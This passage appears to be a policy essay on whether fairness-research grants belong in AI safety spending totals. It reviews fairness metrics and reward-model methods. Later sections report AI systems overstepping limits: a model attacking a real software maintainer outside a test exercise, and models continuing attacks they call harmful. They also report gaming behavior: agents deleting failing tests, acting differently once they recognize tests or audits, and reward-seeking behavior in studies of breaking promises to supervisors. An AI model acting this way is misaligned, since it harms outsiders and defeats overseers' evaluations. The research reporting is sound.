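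*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) treats debiasing as a narrower case of deciding what to align a system with. One well-known method edits the numerical representations that language software uses for words. It removes the association between "receptionist" and "female" but keeps the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to judge that the first is a stereotype and the second is part of the word's meaning.

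*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the fullest account of what these cases have in common. It uses the principal-agent framework from economics, which describes what can go wrong when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), as shareholders do with managers. When the agent is an AI system, even one that isn't advanced, misalignment can arise because its objective differs from what the principal really wants, or because one side has information that the other lacks.

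LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. The police want to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the software on past arrests. Police make more arrests in neighborhoods with more officers. The software therefore rates those neighborhoods as high risk, the police send more officers there, and those officers make more arrests, which become training data for the next version.

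LaCroix also asks whose interests count, since a system can be aligned with one group and misaligned with another. An insurer trying to control costs could have called the original health-care algorithm well aligned, while a sick patient it passed over would have disagreed.

Under this account, some grants would qualify for reasons unrelated to fairness. Duke University's NSF-Amazon award funds a system that shows doctors how it combined a patient's data, and it would qualify because the system reduces unequal information. LaCroix criticizes Gabriel's division for neglecting unequal information as a source of misalignment, along with conflicts over who has the authority to decide.

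Although misalignment can occur at any level of capability, LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. Systems with narrow and easily formalized goals, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, are comparatively easy to align. A loan model also has a narrow task, but its decisions affect many people with opposed interests, so it is probably harder to align than AlphaFold, though easier than a general agent. This weakens the case a compiler could make for discounting fairness grants on the grounds that they concern narrow systems.

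### The word "safety"

Some support for counting fairness research comes from an objection to how people use the word "safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that reserving the word for human extinction implies that discrimination, for example in law enforcement, is not a safety matter for the people it harms. The health-care algorithm is another example. Black patients had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than White patients with the same score, and missing out on extra care could endanger them.

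This is a good reason not to call a narrow total "AI safety research" without qualification. It is a weaker objection to the narrow total itself, because whoever compiles it can label it "research on risks from advanced AI" without denying that discrimination is dangerous. Bristow and colleagues also consider "misalignment" a euphemism for a biased decision about someone's job, credit or criminal record. Someone could therefore want governments to treat discrimination as a safety matter and still dislike the value-specification argument.

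### Whether the argument admits too much

The four premises show that bias mitigation and alignment research face the same kind of problem, but that alone does not make both of them safety research. Economists who study executive pay also ask how to stop an agent from pursuing a poor stand-in for what the principal wants, and nobody counts their grants as AI safety. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem is not specifically about AI either, since it applies to any way of scoring people, including by human officials.

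Product design raises the same difficulty. Suppose a music app recommends the songs that people most often play to the end, and its designers switch to recommending songs that people say they liked. The designers have made a judgment about what listeners value and chosen a better measure of it. If value specification were enough to make work count as AI safety research, the cost of this work would belong in the spending total.

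Gabriel and Ghazavi accept that all large-scale technology carries values. For example, they write that low bridges in New York limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighborhoods to more affluent public spaces. But they argue that AI differs from older technology because it can be opaque, has some autonomy and can respond to its surroundings in ways that surprise its designers. A loan model may well be opaque, but it has little autonomy. They also suggest that people can meaningfully ask whether an AI system is compassionate, which depends on how it would act across many different circumstances. That question makes little sense for a model that can only approve or refuse loans.

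Supporters can reply that the second premise requires harm, which excludes most product design. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The music app's designers want to please listeners, so their work does not qualify. Research on executive pay does not qualify either, because it concerns human agents. Bias mitigation in lending or medicine usually qualifies. Some product work would also qualify, such as stopping a self-driving car from braking at shadows, but companies normally pay for that themselves, so it would seldom affect a total of government research grants.

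The reply works, but it makes harm reduction the test instead of value specification, and the two tests select different grants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that safety researchers usually assume that an outcome is harmful and that it can be measured. Research that questions either assumption often falls outside their definition, and they concede that disputes over whether fairness can be measured bear on whether fairness work counts as harm reduction. The inconsistency proofs that NSF invited are doubtful cases of harm reduction, but they are some of the clearest contributions to value specification because they show where people have to choose. A compiler who relies on the value-specification argument should include them, while one who relies on harm reduction might not.

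Supporters can also point out that narrow totals already contain product design. RLHF can make a chatbot less harmful, but it also makes the chatbot more useful and easier to sell. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes a critic who wrote that alignment work often turns into "product development in disguise". It reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. A researcher who uses a fairness metric at least has to define fairness. The sample leans toward preferences because it comes from papers that cite four influential works, most of them about training on human feedback, but that would not explain why so few of the papers define values. Still, a compiler who accepted the comparison could remove some RLHF research from the total rather than add fairness grants.

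Großmann raises a problem for the premise about stand-ins. People can describe almost any harm as misalignment if they work out what they intended only after something has gone wrong, so Großmann recommends fixing the target in advance. The health-care algorithm was misaligned by this standard, because its stated purpose was to find patients with complex needs and its scores misjudged need. COMPAS is harder to classify because it was meant to predict reoffending, and its high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for Black and White defendants. Calling it misaligned depends on a standard of fairness that Northpointe disputed.

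Someone compiling a narrow total could accept all four premises and still ask how fairness research bears on advanced AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that most technical safety research also uses existing systems, and it bears on future risks only if its lessons carry over. But they add that this assumption is more plausible in some cases than in others, and fairness research on narrow classifiers may be one of the less plausible cases. A hospital algorithm cannot understand what its developers value and then disregard it, as a general agent might. Better specification could therefore fix most of the hospital algorithm's faults but prevent only some of an agent's possible failures.

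## Methods shared by fairness research and preference learning

Fairness grants have a better claim to a place in the total if bias mitigation and alignment research share methods as well as similar problems, because an improvement in one field could then help the other. Some methods overlap. Fairness researchers find out what people consider fair by asking them to compare cases, much as RLHF developers ask people to compare answers, and researchers have begun to train reward models under fairness constraints. Two papers on aligning language models also acknowledge funding from the NSF-Amazon fairness program.

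### Learning what people consider fair

Researchers usually choose a fairness metric themselves and impose it on a model. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, started from particular cases instead, because people who cannot define fairness can often point to an unfair decision. For each pair of individuals, A and B, a participant chooses one of four answers:

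- A fair system must treat A and B the same.
- It must treat A at least as well as B.
- It must treat B at least as well as A.
- It may treat them differently.

The participants' answers become constraints on training. Suppose a participant says that Alice should be at least as likely as Bob to get a loan, but the model approves Bob 80 percent of the time and Alice 50 percent, a violation of 30 percentage points. No useful model could satisfy every constraint exactly, so two settings relax them. The first sets how large a violation is allowed for each pair. If 10 points are allowed, Alice and Bob's pair has an excess of 20. The second caps the average excess over all pairs, with more weight on pairs that more participants agree about. Training then searches for the most accurate model within these limits.

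Jung and colleagues collected judgments from 43 people about defendants in the COMPAS data. Participants differed widely in what they considered fair and in how much their judgments conflicted with accurate prediction. A small fraction of the fairness constraints caused most of the conflict. The researchers fitted each model to one participant's judgments, so the study did not test how well the method combines the views of people who disagree.

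Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, ask people to compare whole classifiers instead of individuals. They assume that a person judges a classifier by a cost of this form:

cost = (1 − λ) × cost of errors + λ × cost of gaps between groups

The person may care more about some errors than others, and more about some gaps than others. The procedure recovers all of these weights, along with λ, by asking which of two classifiers is better. It uses binary search, so each answer halves the range in which a weight can lie, and ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. An official could use this method to decide how much missed reoffenders matter relative to false alarms without naming a number.

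The answers can come from an expert, a panel or a whole population of users. For an online service, Hiranandani and colleagues suggest running two classifiers side by side and treating higher user engagement with one as a preference for it. Engagement would again be a stand-in, since people may use a service more without thinking it fairer.

Jung and colleagues' method and RLHF both rely on comparisons because people are often better at choosing between two options than at putting a number on one. The first uses the comparisons to constrain a model as it learns to predict reoffending, whereas in RLHF the reward model learns to predict the comparisons themselves.

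### A reward model as a classifier

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that two statisticians published in 1952. Each answer has a score. If two answers to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

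Developers have a record of which answers people chose but not of the scores, so they adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the chosen answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the answer with the score of 2, and 1.31 if the person picked the other one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

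During training, a reward model is a binary classifier. Its input is a pair of answers, its label is the one a person chose, and it predicts the answer to which it gives a probability above one half. A loan model is built the same way, with an applicant as the input and repayment as the label, so researchers can apply a fairness metric to a reward model with only small changes.

Fairness researchers also study paired comparisons. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) includes two methods for recovering a ranking from pairwise judgments when the judges may be biased. People who compare chatbot answers for preference learning can also be biased.

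A lender uses its trained classifier to make decisions, while a developer uses the trained reward model's scores to fine-tune a second system, the chatbot. Fine-tuning rewards high scores but penalizes large changes from the chatbot's original behavior, and a setting called β controls the size of this penalty. Researchers call the resulting behavior a policy, meaning the probability that the chatbot gives each possible answer to each prompt.

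### Fairness constraints on a reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, make the most direct use of this overlap. Their method, FARO, trains a reward model on people's choices under a fairness constraint:

minimize L, subject to |qᵢ − qⱼ| ≤ τ for every pair of groups i and j

L is the average Bradley-Terry penalty, q measures how the model performs for a group, and τ is the largest gap allowed. The groups can be people who use the chatbot or people the prompts mention.

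For demographic parity, q is the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people actually preferred. If the average is 0.75 for comparisons from group A and 0.65 for comparisons from group B, the gap is 0.10, and a tolerance of 0.02 would force training to close most of it. Because a "positive" outcome in FARO means agreeing with a person's recorded choice, the constraint is closer to equal accuracy than to demographic parity in lending, which requires equal approval rates whether or not the applicants would repay. Choi and colleagues also adapt equalized odds and a version that compares groups only among people who share a trait the system may legitimately use, such as age in a teaching app.

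The constraints enter training through a Lagrangian, a standard way to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

minimize over the model, maximize over λ ≥ 0: L + λ × (violation of the constraints)

Each constraint has its own λ, which acts as a price for breaking it. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Fit the reward model at the current prices, which start at zero.
2. Raise the price of every constraint that the model still breaks.
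3. Fit the model again, and repeat.
4. Average the models from all the rounds.

Two shortcuts make this practical. The constraints use the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves a yes-or-no prediction the same, which gives no information about how to adjust the model during training. The method also compares each group with one reference group instead of comparing every pair, so nine groups need eight comparisons rather than 36. If each group is within 0.01 of the reference group, any two are within 0.02 of each other.

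Choi and colleagues first tested the method on ACSEmployment, a fairness benchmark in which a model uses US census survey records to predict whether someone has a job.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.877 | 0.037 | 0.112 |
| Adjustment after training | 0.879 | 0.026 | 0.109 |
| FARO with demographic parity | 0.889 | 0.007 | 0.111 |
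| FARO with equalized odds | 0.884 | 0.012 | 0.073 |

FARO cut the parity gap by about four fifths without losing accuracy. The small gain in accuracy is within the margin of error, and the original gap of 0.037 is uncertain by 0.026 either way. The demographic parity version left the equalized odds gap almost unchanged. The equalized odds version narrowed both gaps, but its parity gap was larger than the parity version's, so someone still has to choose a metric. The experiment used a narrow classifier rather than a reward model, so although it is evidence that the training procedure works, it doesn't show that the procedure makes chatbots fairer.

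For language models, the researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of human preferences that includes the background of each person who gave them. They tested three small chatbots, Gemma, Phi and Qwen, on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. With the demographic parity version, the bias score on these questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen. Accuracy on the same questions fell by less than a point for Gemma and rose for the other two. The equalized odds version helped less, and Gemma's score fell only to 13.0.

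The comparison used the original chatbot as its baseline rather than a reward model trained on PRISM without a fairness constraint, so part of the improvement could come from the PRISM data. The constraint probably accounts for some of it, since the three versions of FARO used the same data and reduced bias by different amounts.

In a second test, each chatbot wrote ten responses to a prompt, and the reward model picked one. A separate program then scored the chosen response's toxicity relative to responses taken directly from the chatbot. The ratio was 0.19 for the best FARO version of Gemma, compared with 0.71 for the unmodified model. The other two chatbots improved much less, from 1.01 to 0.93 and from 0.95 to 0.91.

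### From a fair reward to a fair policy

A fair reward model is of little use if fine-tuning still produces an unfair chatbot. Choi and colleagues offer a theorem to rule this out. If two chatbots start from the same model and are fine-tuned with the same β, one on a FARO reward and the other on an ordinary reward learned from the same data, then according to the theorem the first will be at least as fair as the second, apart from a small slack. The slack shrinks with more rounds of FARO training, a more precise fit in each round, and more comparisons from the smallest group. The part that depends on comparisons is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as much data from that group.

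The proof uses a known formula for the ideal result of fine-tuning:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

A larger difference in reward therefore produces a larger shift in probability. The researchers conclude from this that a smaller fairness gap in the reward always leads to a smaller fairness gap in the policy, but that conclusion needs a further condition because the policy also depends on how the chatbot behaved before fine-tuning.

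A made-up example shows how it can fail. A chatbot gives detailed answers to 75 percent of questions from group A and 50 percent of questions from group B, and an auditor wants the two rates to be equal. People in group A have no preference between detailed and short answers, while people in group B choose the detailed one three times out of four. An ordinary reward model learns both patterns. With β at 1, fine-tuning leaves group A's rate at 75 percent and triples the odds of a detailed answer for group B, which raises group B's rate to 75 percent and makes the chatbot fair by the auditor's measure.

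If the reward model must satisfy demographic parity exactly, it has to do as badly for group B as it does for group A. Group A is equally likely to choose either answer, so no model can give the chosen answer an average probability above one half. The model can match that for group B only by scoring detailed and short answers the same. Fine-tuning then changes nothing, and the 25-point gap remains.

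In this example, the ordinary reward happened to work against a bias the chatbot already had. A fair reward is much more likely to help when the starting chatbot is roughly fair or when the ordinary reward would make its bias worse, but a developer would still have to measure the finished chatbot's bias.

A second result bounds how much fine-tuning can widen the fairness gap. The policy's gap can exceed the starting chatbot's by at most √(2K), where K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting chatbot. If K is 0.02, the gap can grow by at most 0.2. Once K reaches 0.5, the limit is 1 and the bound is no longer useful, because a gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1.

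The language-model experiments did not test either result directly, because the researchers used the reward model to choose among answers rather than to fine-tune the chatbots.

### What happens to a minority's preferences

FARO constrains a single reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argued in *MaxMin-RLHF* that when groups want different things, one reward model cannot serve them all. Its training data mix the groups' choices, so at best it learns their average, weighted by each group's share of the data.

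They derived a lower bound on the cost to a group. The alignment gap is the difference between the reward that the group would get from a chatbot tuned for it alone and the reward it gets from the shared one:

gap ≥ λ / (64β²L) × ε(1 − η) / D²

- η is the group's share of the feedback.
- ε measures how distinct its preferences are. With two groups, it is the distance between their preferences, and it is zero if they agree.
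- β is the fine-tuning penalty, and λ, L and D are constants that depend on the model and the training objective.

The bound grows as a group becomes smaller or more unusual. For a group that supplies half the feedback, 1 − η is 0.5. For a group outnumbered ten to one it is 0.91, which raises the bound by about 80 percent. More data would not help unless it changed the group's share. (The outline of the proof squares an earlier bound that contains ε(1 − η), so the final bound may depend on the square of that term. It would still rise in the same circumstances.)

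Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and training one reward model on the groups' combined choices.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2:1 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 6:1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 10:1 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Most of the loss had already occurred when one group was twice the size of the other. At a ratio of 10:1, the reward model was worse than a coin flip for the minority because it predicted the majority's choice where the two groups disagreed. The majority gained only about five points from the imbalance.

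The first stage of the remedy trains a separate reward model for each group, without data on who belongs to which group. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. In the experiments, it had sorted everyone correctly after the fourth round. The second stage fine-tunes one chatbot. At every step, it finds the group that currently gets the lowest reward and updates the chatbot to serve that group better. The researchers took this max-min rule from social choice theory, where it is called the egalitarian rule.

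GPT-4 then judged how often each fine-tuned chatbot beat the model it started from. Each cell lists the win rate by group A's preferences, then by group B's. Group B is the minority in the 10:1 column.

| Dataset | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, 1:1 | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
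| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Compared with the 10:1 models, MaxMin-RLHF scored 10 to 15 points higher for the minority and no lower for the majority. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on groups of equal size, so the 1:1 models are the fairer comparison. Against those, group B gained eight points on one dataset and two or three on the others, and the test had only 50 questions. The results are good evidence that a single reward model serves a minority poorly, but weaker evidence that the max-min rule fixes this when the minority is small.

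### Later work on worst-off groups

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar rule without training a reward model. Its method fine-tunes the chatbot directly on people's choices and gives more weight to a group as its losses build up. It also includes the group's identity in the prompt, so the chatbot can learn to answer groups differently instead of giving them all the same compromise answer.

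They acknowledge that a max-min rule may be too conservative and lower average performance. For example, suppose a chatbot satisfies 80 percent of a group that makes up nine tenths of its users, and 50 percent of the remaining tenth. A max-min rule would accept a change that lowered satisfaction in the large group to 60 percent and raised it in the small group to 52 percent, although average satisfaction would fall from 77 to about 59 percent. Choosing between max-min and the average is another decision about values, like choosing between fairness metrics.

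Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found a more basic weakness in MaxMin-RLHF. It learns each group's reward model from that group's data alone, so it does worst when the neediest group is also small. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the statistical error in its reward model is roughly ten times what the full dataset would give. When the researchers repeated one of the original experiments with different group sizes, the two groups came close to parity under MaxMin-RLHF only when the minority's share reached about 20 percent.

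Because groups usually agree on some things, their alternative learns a common set of traits from everyone's comparisons and then learns how much each group cares about each trait. They tested it on writing movie reviews and solving school math problems. In the math task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority also wanted short ones and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations.

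| Task and minority share | MaxMin-RLHF | Shared traits | Policy trained on the true preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Reviews, 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Math, 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Math, 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The figures are average scores, judged by the minority's preferences. Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On the math problems, MaxMin-RLHF was ahead once the minority reached 15 percent, presumably because the group then supplied enough data of its own. A developer would therefore need to know the groups' sizes before choosing a method.

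A much smaller study, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), tested only the first stage. The researchers simulated 60 raters with three styles of preference and gave each inferred group its own reward model. Compared with one shared model, this raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The group that the shared model had served best became the worst served, even though its own accuracy rose from 56.2 to 63.5 percent. The study adds little about how real systems would behave, because the dataset had only 971 comparisons, the reward models were simple logistic regressions, and the researchers did not fine-tune a chatbot.

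All of these studies rely on small models, or on simulated or constructed groups whose preferences the researchers set in advance. Fairness researchers would recognize the problem they address, since a lender's model can also be accurate on average but poor for a group with little data. But a lender's predictions can be checked against whether applicants repay, whereas a reward model has no correct answer when two groups disagree, because a short response can be better for one person and worse for another.

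### Alignment papers that credit fairness awards

Fairness money has helped pay for alignment research in at least two cases, which makes the shared methods matter more to a spending total. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge NSF award 2147276, from the NSF-Amazon program, which supported two of them, including Furong Huang of the University of Maryland. According to Maryland Today, Huang was among the researchers on the university's two projects from the 2022 round. The award probably funded the larger project, on admissions. Its description in 2022 gave little reason to expect a paper on training chatbots.

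The other paper, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), credits NSF award 2040880 from the same program. Judging by its number, NSF appears to have made the award in the 2021 round. Most of the paper's authors worked at Harvard.

The paper examines how much freedom people have when they compare answers for a preference dataset. Developers often describe alignment in terms of principles such as "be helpful" or "avoid racism", but a person choosing between two answers has to decide what the principles imply. Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles and two widely used safety datasets, and had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better fit each principle. A pair could turn out in one of three ways:

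- At least one principle favored an answer and none favored the other, which they call consensus.
- Some principles favored one answer and some the other, which they call conflict.
- No principle favored either answer.

The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs, leaving the person choosing to decide which principle should win. More surprisingly, when the principles agreed on an answer, people still chose the other one 28.9 percent of the time in one dataset and 14.4 percent in the other. Some of these choices may reflect GPT-4o's errors or considerations missing from the 21 principles, and the people choosing had not been working from this list. Even so, a reward model trained on such data learns many choices that the principles cannot explain.

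This work is relevant to value specification for chatbots, and a narrow total would probably include it if a safety program had paid for it. But neither paper shows how much of its cost the fairness program covered. Chakraborty and colleagues thank nine organizations, including four US defense funders and several companies. Buyl and colleagues thank a second NSF program, public funders in Belgium, Britain and the European Union, and Apple and OpenAI.

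The two papers are also hand-picked examples, and nobody has published the rate at which fairness awards lead to alignment research. If the program's 34 awards had each produced 20 papers, these two would be about 0.3 percent of the output. The true share could be much higher, because other papers may carry similar acknowledgments. Counting awards by what they produced would require checking all the papers.

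Ideas from fairness research can also reach alignment work that no fairness grant paid for. Choi and colleagues, whose paper applies fairness constraints to reward models most directly, thank German research organizations and the US Office of Naval Research but no fairness program. Their use of fairness ideas is a reason to value the earlier research, but it doesn't add to what governments spent on their paper.

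### Whose preferences count, and whether a model acts on them

The fact that two fields use the same formula is weak evidence that they study the same problem. The Elo ratings used in chess turn a difference between two scores into a probability much as the Bradley-Terry model does, but nobody counts research on chess ratings as AI safety.

Critics can go further and say that these methods solve the wrong part of the problem. Fairness constraints and max-min rules determine whose preferences count in the reward, but not whether the finished model will act on those preferences, particularly if a capable model learns to get high scores from its grader instead of doing what people want.

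Buyl and colleagues offer some evidence that the second step can fail even in ordinary chatbots. For each system, they ranked the principles by how often each won when it conflicted with others, and calculated the share of pairs of principles that the system ordered differently from people. The reward models they trained learned people's priorities fairly well, differing from people on 14 to 21 percent of pairs. Chatbots fine-tuned on those reward models differed on 44 to 71 percent, which was slightly further from people than before RLHF.

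This evidence is limited because the researchers asked each chatbot which of two answers it preferred, and its choices may not match the answers it would write itself. Also, one of the two chatbots went against a consensus of principles about two thirds of the time on one dataset, both before and after fine-tuning, so it may simply have handled the question format badly.

Supporters can reply that the objection also applies to RLHF. A method that makes a reward model more accurate does not ensure that the chatbot will act on the reward, yet narrow totals often include such work as alignment research. Anyone who counts that work has no good reason to exclude a method that makes the same reward model more accurate for a minority. Even a chatbot that follows the reward model perfectly will often give a minority group the answers its members like less if the model predicts their choices correctly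 only 42 percent of the time.

The reply is sound, but it covers only fairness research whose methods can be used in preference learning. Lagrangian training and methods for learning people's views of fairness carry over quite directly. Moving a decision threshold, one of the main ways to make a loan model fairer, is of little use here. As Choi and colleagues point out, adjusting a threshold leaves the underlying probabilities unchanged, and fine-tuning depends on the scores behind those probabilities. This argument therefore gives a good deal of support to counting a grant to learn from people who disagree about fairness as AI safety spending, but little to counting a grant to study loan thresholds.

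## Why narrow fairness metrics may say little about controlling general agents

When a lender changes the threshold in its loan system, the system applies the new threshold to the next applicant. People who study advanced AI worry that such an AI could understand a new policy and still follow the old one. The case for leaving fairness grants out of a spending total rests largely on this difference. Its proponents can accept that discrimination is harmful and that bias mitigation specifies values, but they doubt that lessons from a system that always does what its operator sets it to do will hold for one that might do something else.

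This doubt would justify the funding overview's decision to leave fairness out.

### The conditions behind a fairness metric

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, observe that people who justify decisions based on predictions often leave their choices and assumptions implicit. For a fairness metric on a classifier, four conditions matter most:

- The system makes one fixed kind of decision, many times over.
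- The auditor knows which group each person belongs to.
- The outcome that the decision depends on eventually becomes visible.
- The system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

Fairness metrics require a fixed decision because they compare rates, and a rate requires a count of similar decisions. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) uses a typical setup, in which a decision maker handles many cases of the same type, and the decision D and an unknown fact Y can each be 0 or 1. For a loan, D = 1 means approval and Y = 1 means repayment. Demographic parity compares P(D = 1) across groups, and equalized odds compares P(D = 1 | Y).

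Now suppose a bank asks a coding agent to repair a fault in its payment software.

| Condition | Loan classifier | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed decision | Approve or refuse | Hundreds of different actions, including some that nobody listed in advance |
| Known groups | Applicants, whose group an auditor can record or estimate | Customers, colleagues and outsiders whom the changes may affect later |
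| Observable outcome | Repayment, at least for approved applicants | Passing tests, which may miss damage that appears months later |
| No response to measurement | The same inputs give the same score | The agent may notice signs of a test and act differently |

If a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code, an auditor has no approval rate to compute. The auditor could count how often agents delete tests, but only if someone had already thought of that failure, and the count would not measure differences between groups of people.

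Real lending does not meet all the conditions either, because lenders cannot see whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) adds that lenders and employers decide on people one at a time or in batches, and use the results to set later policy. That process is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards, than to a single test on a fixed dataset.

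According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), an algorithm can satisfy a fairness metric up to a set number of decisions and then act with bias. An auditor who checks the first 1,000 decisions can therefore use the metric to establish equal treatment only in those 1,000. This limit matters much more for agents. A loan model would be unlikely to change at decision 1,001 unless someone had built it that way or the applicants had changed, but a capable agent might change without anyone planning it if it could tell that the audit was over.

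Classifiers are also easier to control because people keep the decision rule outside the model. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that unfairness comes from the decision about how to use a prediction, not from the prediction itself. A bank writes the decision rule for its loan model and can inspect or suspend that rule without changing the model. In a coding agent, one model does most of the predicting, deciding and acting, so an official has no separate rule to adjust.

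Some fairness research is closer to the study of agents. In *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) compare work on algorithmic fairness, which mostly studies predictive systems, with work on ethical decision making, which mostly studies planning and sequential decisions. They ask what each could borrow from the other. The objection that fairness metrics may say little about controlling general agents would only partly apply to a fairness grant for work on planning.

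### Knowing a value and acting on it

A capable agent may be able to say what people want and still do something else, and specifying a value such as fairness more precisely does little to prevent that.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model went outside the exercise and tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

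The model had described the maintainer in its reasoning as a simulated part of the exercise. If that was a simple mistake, the incident is weak evidence about whether the model acts on what it knows. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the situation with a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks, the model periodically summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

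After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behavior did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Both sides can cite that last result. The plain prohibition worked in 22 of 25 runs, while 16 facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion worked in none, so stating the limit explicitly helped a lot. But a 12 percent failure rate is high for such a direct instruction, even though developers would normally put it somewhere more prominent than a summary.

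Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The finding depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and actions. Mythos 5 also gave the most invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. They think training that favors finishing tasks may be responsible, but they had little information about how the models were trained.

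In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 attempted the last stage of an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while the other six did so in 8 percent or fewer. Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. The researchers could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognizing tests, a problem an auditor does not have when a loan model shows a smaller gap on a second measurement.

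These experiments all involved cybersecurity, and much of the analysis relies on what the models wrote about themselves. None measured fairness. If the same gap exists in fairness, many bias tests for language models would miss it because they consist of questions, like the multiple-choice set that Choi and colleagues used. A model could score well by picking out the fair answers and still treat applicants unfairly while working through a thousand résumés.

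### Training a model to please its grader

Such gaps may arise because training rewards whatever a grader, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests, scores highly. A model whose goals match its developers' and one whose goal is a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, so developers cannot tell them apart by watching them in training.

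Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of made-up documents, such as memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants and never how an AI system behaves, so the model has no behavior to imitate.

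The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please its users.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete a coding task. The measure is a difference between two rates of promise-breaking:

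gap = R(grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty) − R(grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion)

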